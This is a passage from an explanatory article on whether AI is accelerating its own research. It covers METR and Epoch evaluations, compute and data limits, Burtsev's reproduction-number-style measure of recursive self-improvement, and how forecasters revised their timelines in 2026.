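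Yet AI did poorly on judgement in METR's November tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is compatible with the earlier result on choosing experiments, because choosing experiments for a given research task is easier to check than deciding what is worth measuring. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six models its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully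 automate AI research.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than public estimates typically suggested. This supports the idea that software alone can produce rapid progress, although a count of operations in the final training run leaves out the compute that researchers used for earlier experiments. Kaplan's account also doesn't show whether people or AI found the better algorithms.

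### Compute, slow experiments and takeoff

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments do need that much. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full size, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Better choices of experiment, like those in *TasteVal*, would also let them learn more from the same chips.

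Training data may become another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Models can make their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer, but progress in a field such as biology may have to wait for laboratory results. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

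Progress can be fast without feeding on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that separates the two:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after review, testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, each improvement raises research productivity more than enough to offset the growing difficulty, and its effects grow from one generation of AI to the next. If R is below 1, the effects fade.

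Suppose a is 1.5, σ is 1, and half of the benefit survives (χ = 0.5), so R is 0.75. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress but leaves R at 0.75. If the company reviews AI's work more efficiently and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and improvement starts to amplify itself, even though the models are no more capable. Someone who watched only benchmark scores might notice the faster progress from extra researchers or chips but miss the rise in R.

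Slow development cycles also limit the speed of amplification. With unlimited research capacity, the extra progress from an improvement would grow by a factor of R in each cycle. If a cycle takes six months, that extra progress would double in about 23 months when R is 1.2 and in six months when R is 2. Burtsev also shows that R can fall below 1 again as the remaining ideas become harder to find, so a period of self-amplifying progress can end before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

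The known facts fit fast progress better than a takeoff. A doubled pace at one company is far short of a takeoff, which would fit many years of progress into one or two, and AI is still weaker than people at some of the judgement that research requires. The doubling also doesn't establish that R is above 1. Estimating R would require measuring, over several generations of models, how much each improvement speeds up the next and how much harder the next one is. METR's study is a start on measuring the speedup.

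### Who changed their minds in late 2026

METR's study surprised several people who follow AI closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it led many to expect automated research sooner, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Progress in 2025 had given him reason for caution. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only a little over two. He concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

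Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, changed her mind first about what AI could do and then about its effect on research. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6's public time horizon reached about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, after reading the study of Anthropic, which used internal data, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

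Checking old forecasts changed Todd's mind. He had doubted that the faster trend would last, and he had misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores had hidden how fast AI was improving. The headline of Croxton's November article also quoted an expert who admitted to being "seriously wrong".

Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly. He argues that insiders had said for months that their unpublished results pointed to rapid acceleration, so nobody should have been surprised when an outsider who saw those results agreed. He has a point, but people who distrusted companies with a product to sell had good reason to wait for an independent check. They still have to take part of that check on trust because of the redactions.

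Others have not changed their expectations, or think forecasters should expect slower progress. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them. Naam thinks the data from OpenAI and Google should make people expect slower progress, and criticizes Anthropic for not publishing data of the same quality. Such data would let outsiders test an obvious objection to Naam's argument, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.
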